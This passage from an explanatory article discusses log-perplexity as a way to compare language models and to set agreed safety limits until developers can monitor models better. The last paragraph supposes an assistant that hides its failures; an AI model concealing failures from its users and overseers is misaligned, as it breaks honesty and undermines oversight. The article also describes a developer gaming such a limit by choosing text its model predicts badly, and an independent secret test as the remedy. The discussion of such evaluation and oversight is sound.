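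Microsoft avoided both problems when it published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because OpenAI let it use the same text and it already used the same tokeniser. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this a special case and suggested using bits per byte and new shared texts to compare other developers' models.

Even a perfect comparison would miss much of what makes current models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. thezvi notes that the figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who relied on them would have thought OpenAI made little progress while its models learned to solve competition mathematics and repair real software.

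Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he didn't propose a first limit or a date. Developers usually have reason to make their models look better, but one close to a limit would gain by choosing text that its model predicts badly. An independent body would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test itself. It would need access to the token probabilities of unreleased models, which few outsiders get today.

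The measure is more useful for following one developer over time, provided the text and tokeniser stay the same. Outsiders would learn from a sudden drop that a much stronger base model exists, perhaps months before it appears in a product. Ajeya Cotra of METR and thezvi have both urged other companies to publish their figures, though thezvi thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December because of its recent stock market listing.

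Log-perplexity is a poor guide to how an AI product behaves, because it is measured on the base model, before the later training that shapes much of that behavior. A developer could build two assistants on the same base model, one that reports its failures honestly and one that hides them, and the published log-perplexity would be the same for both.
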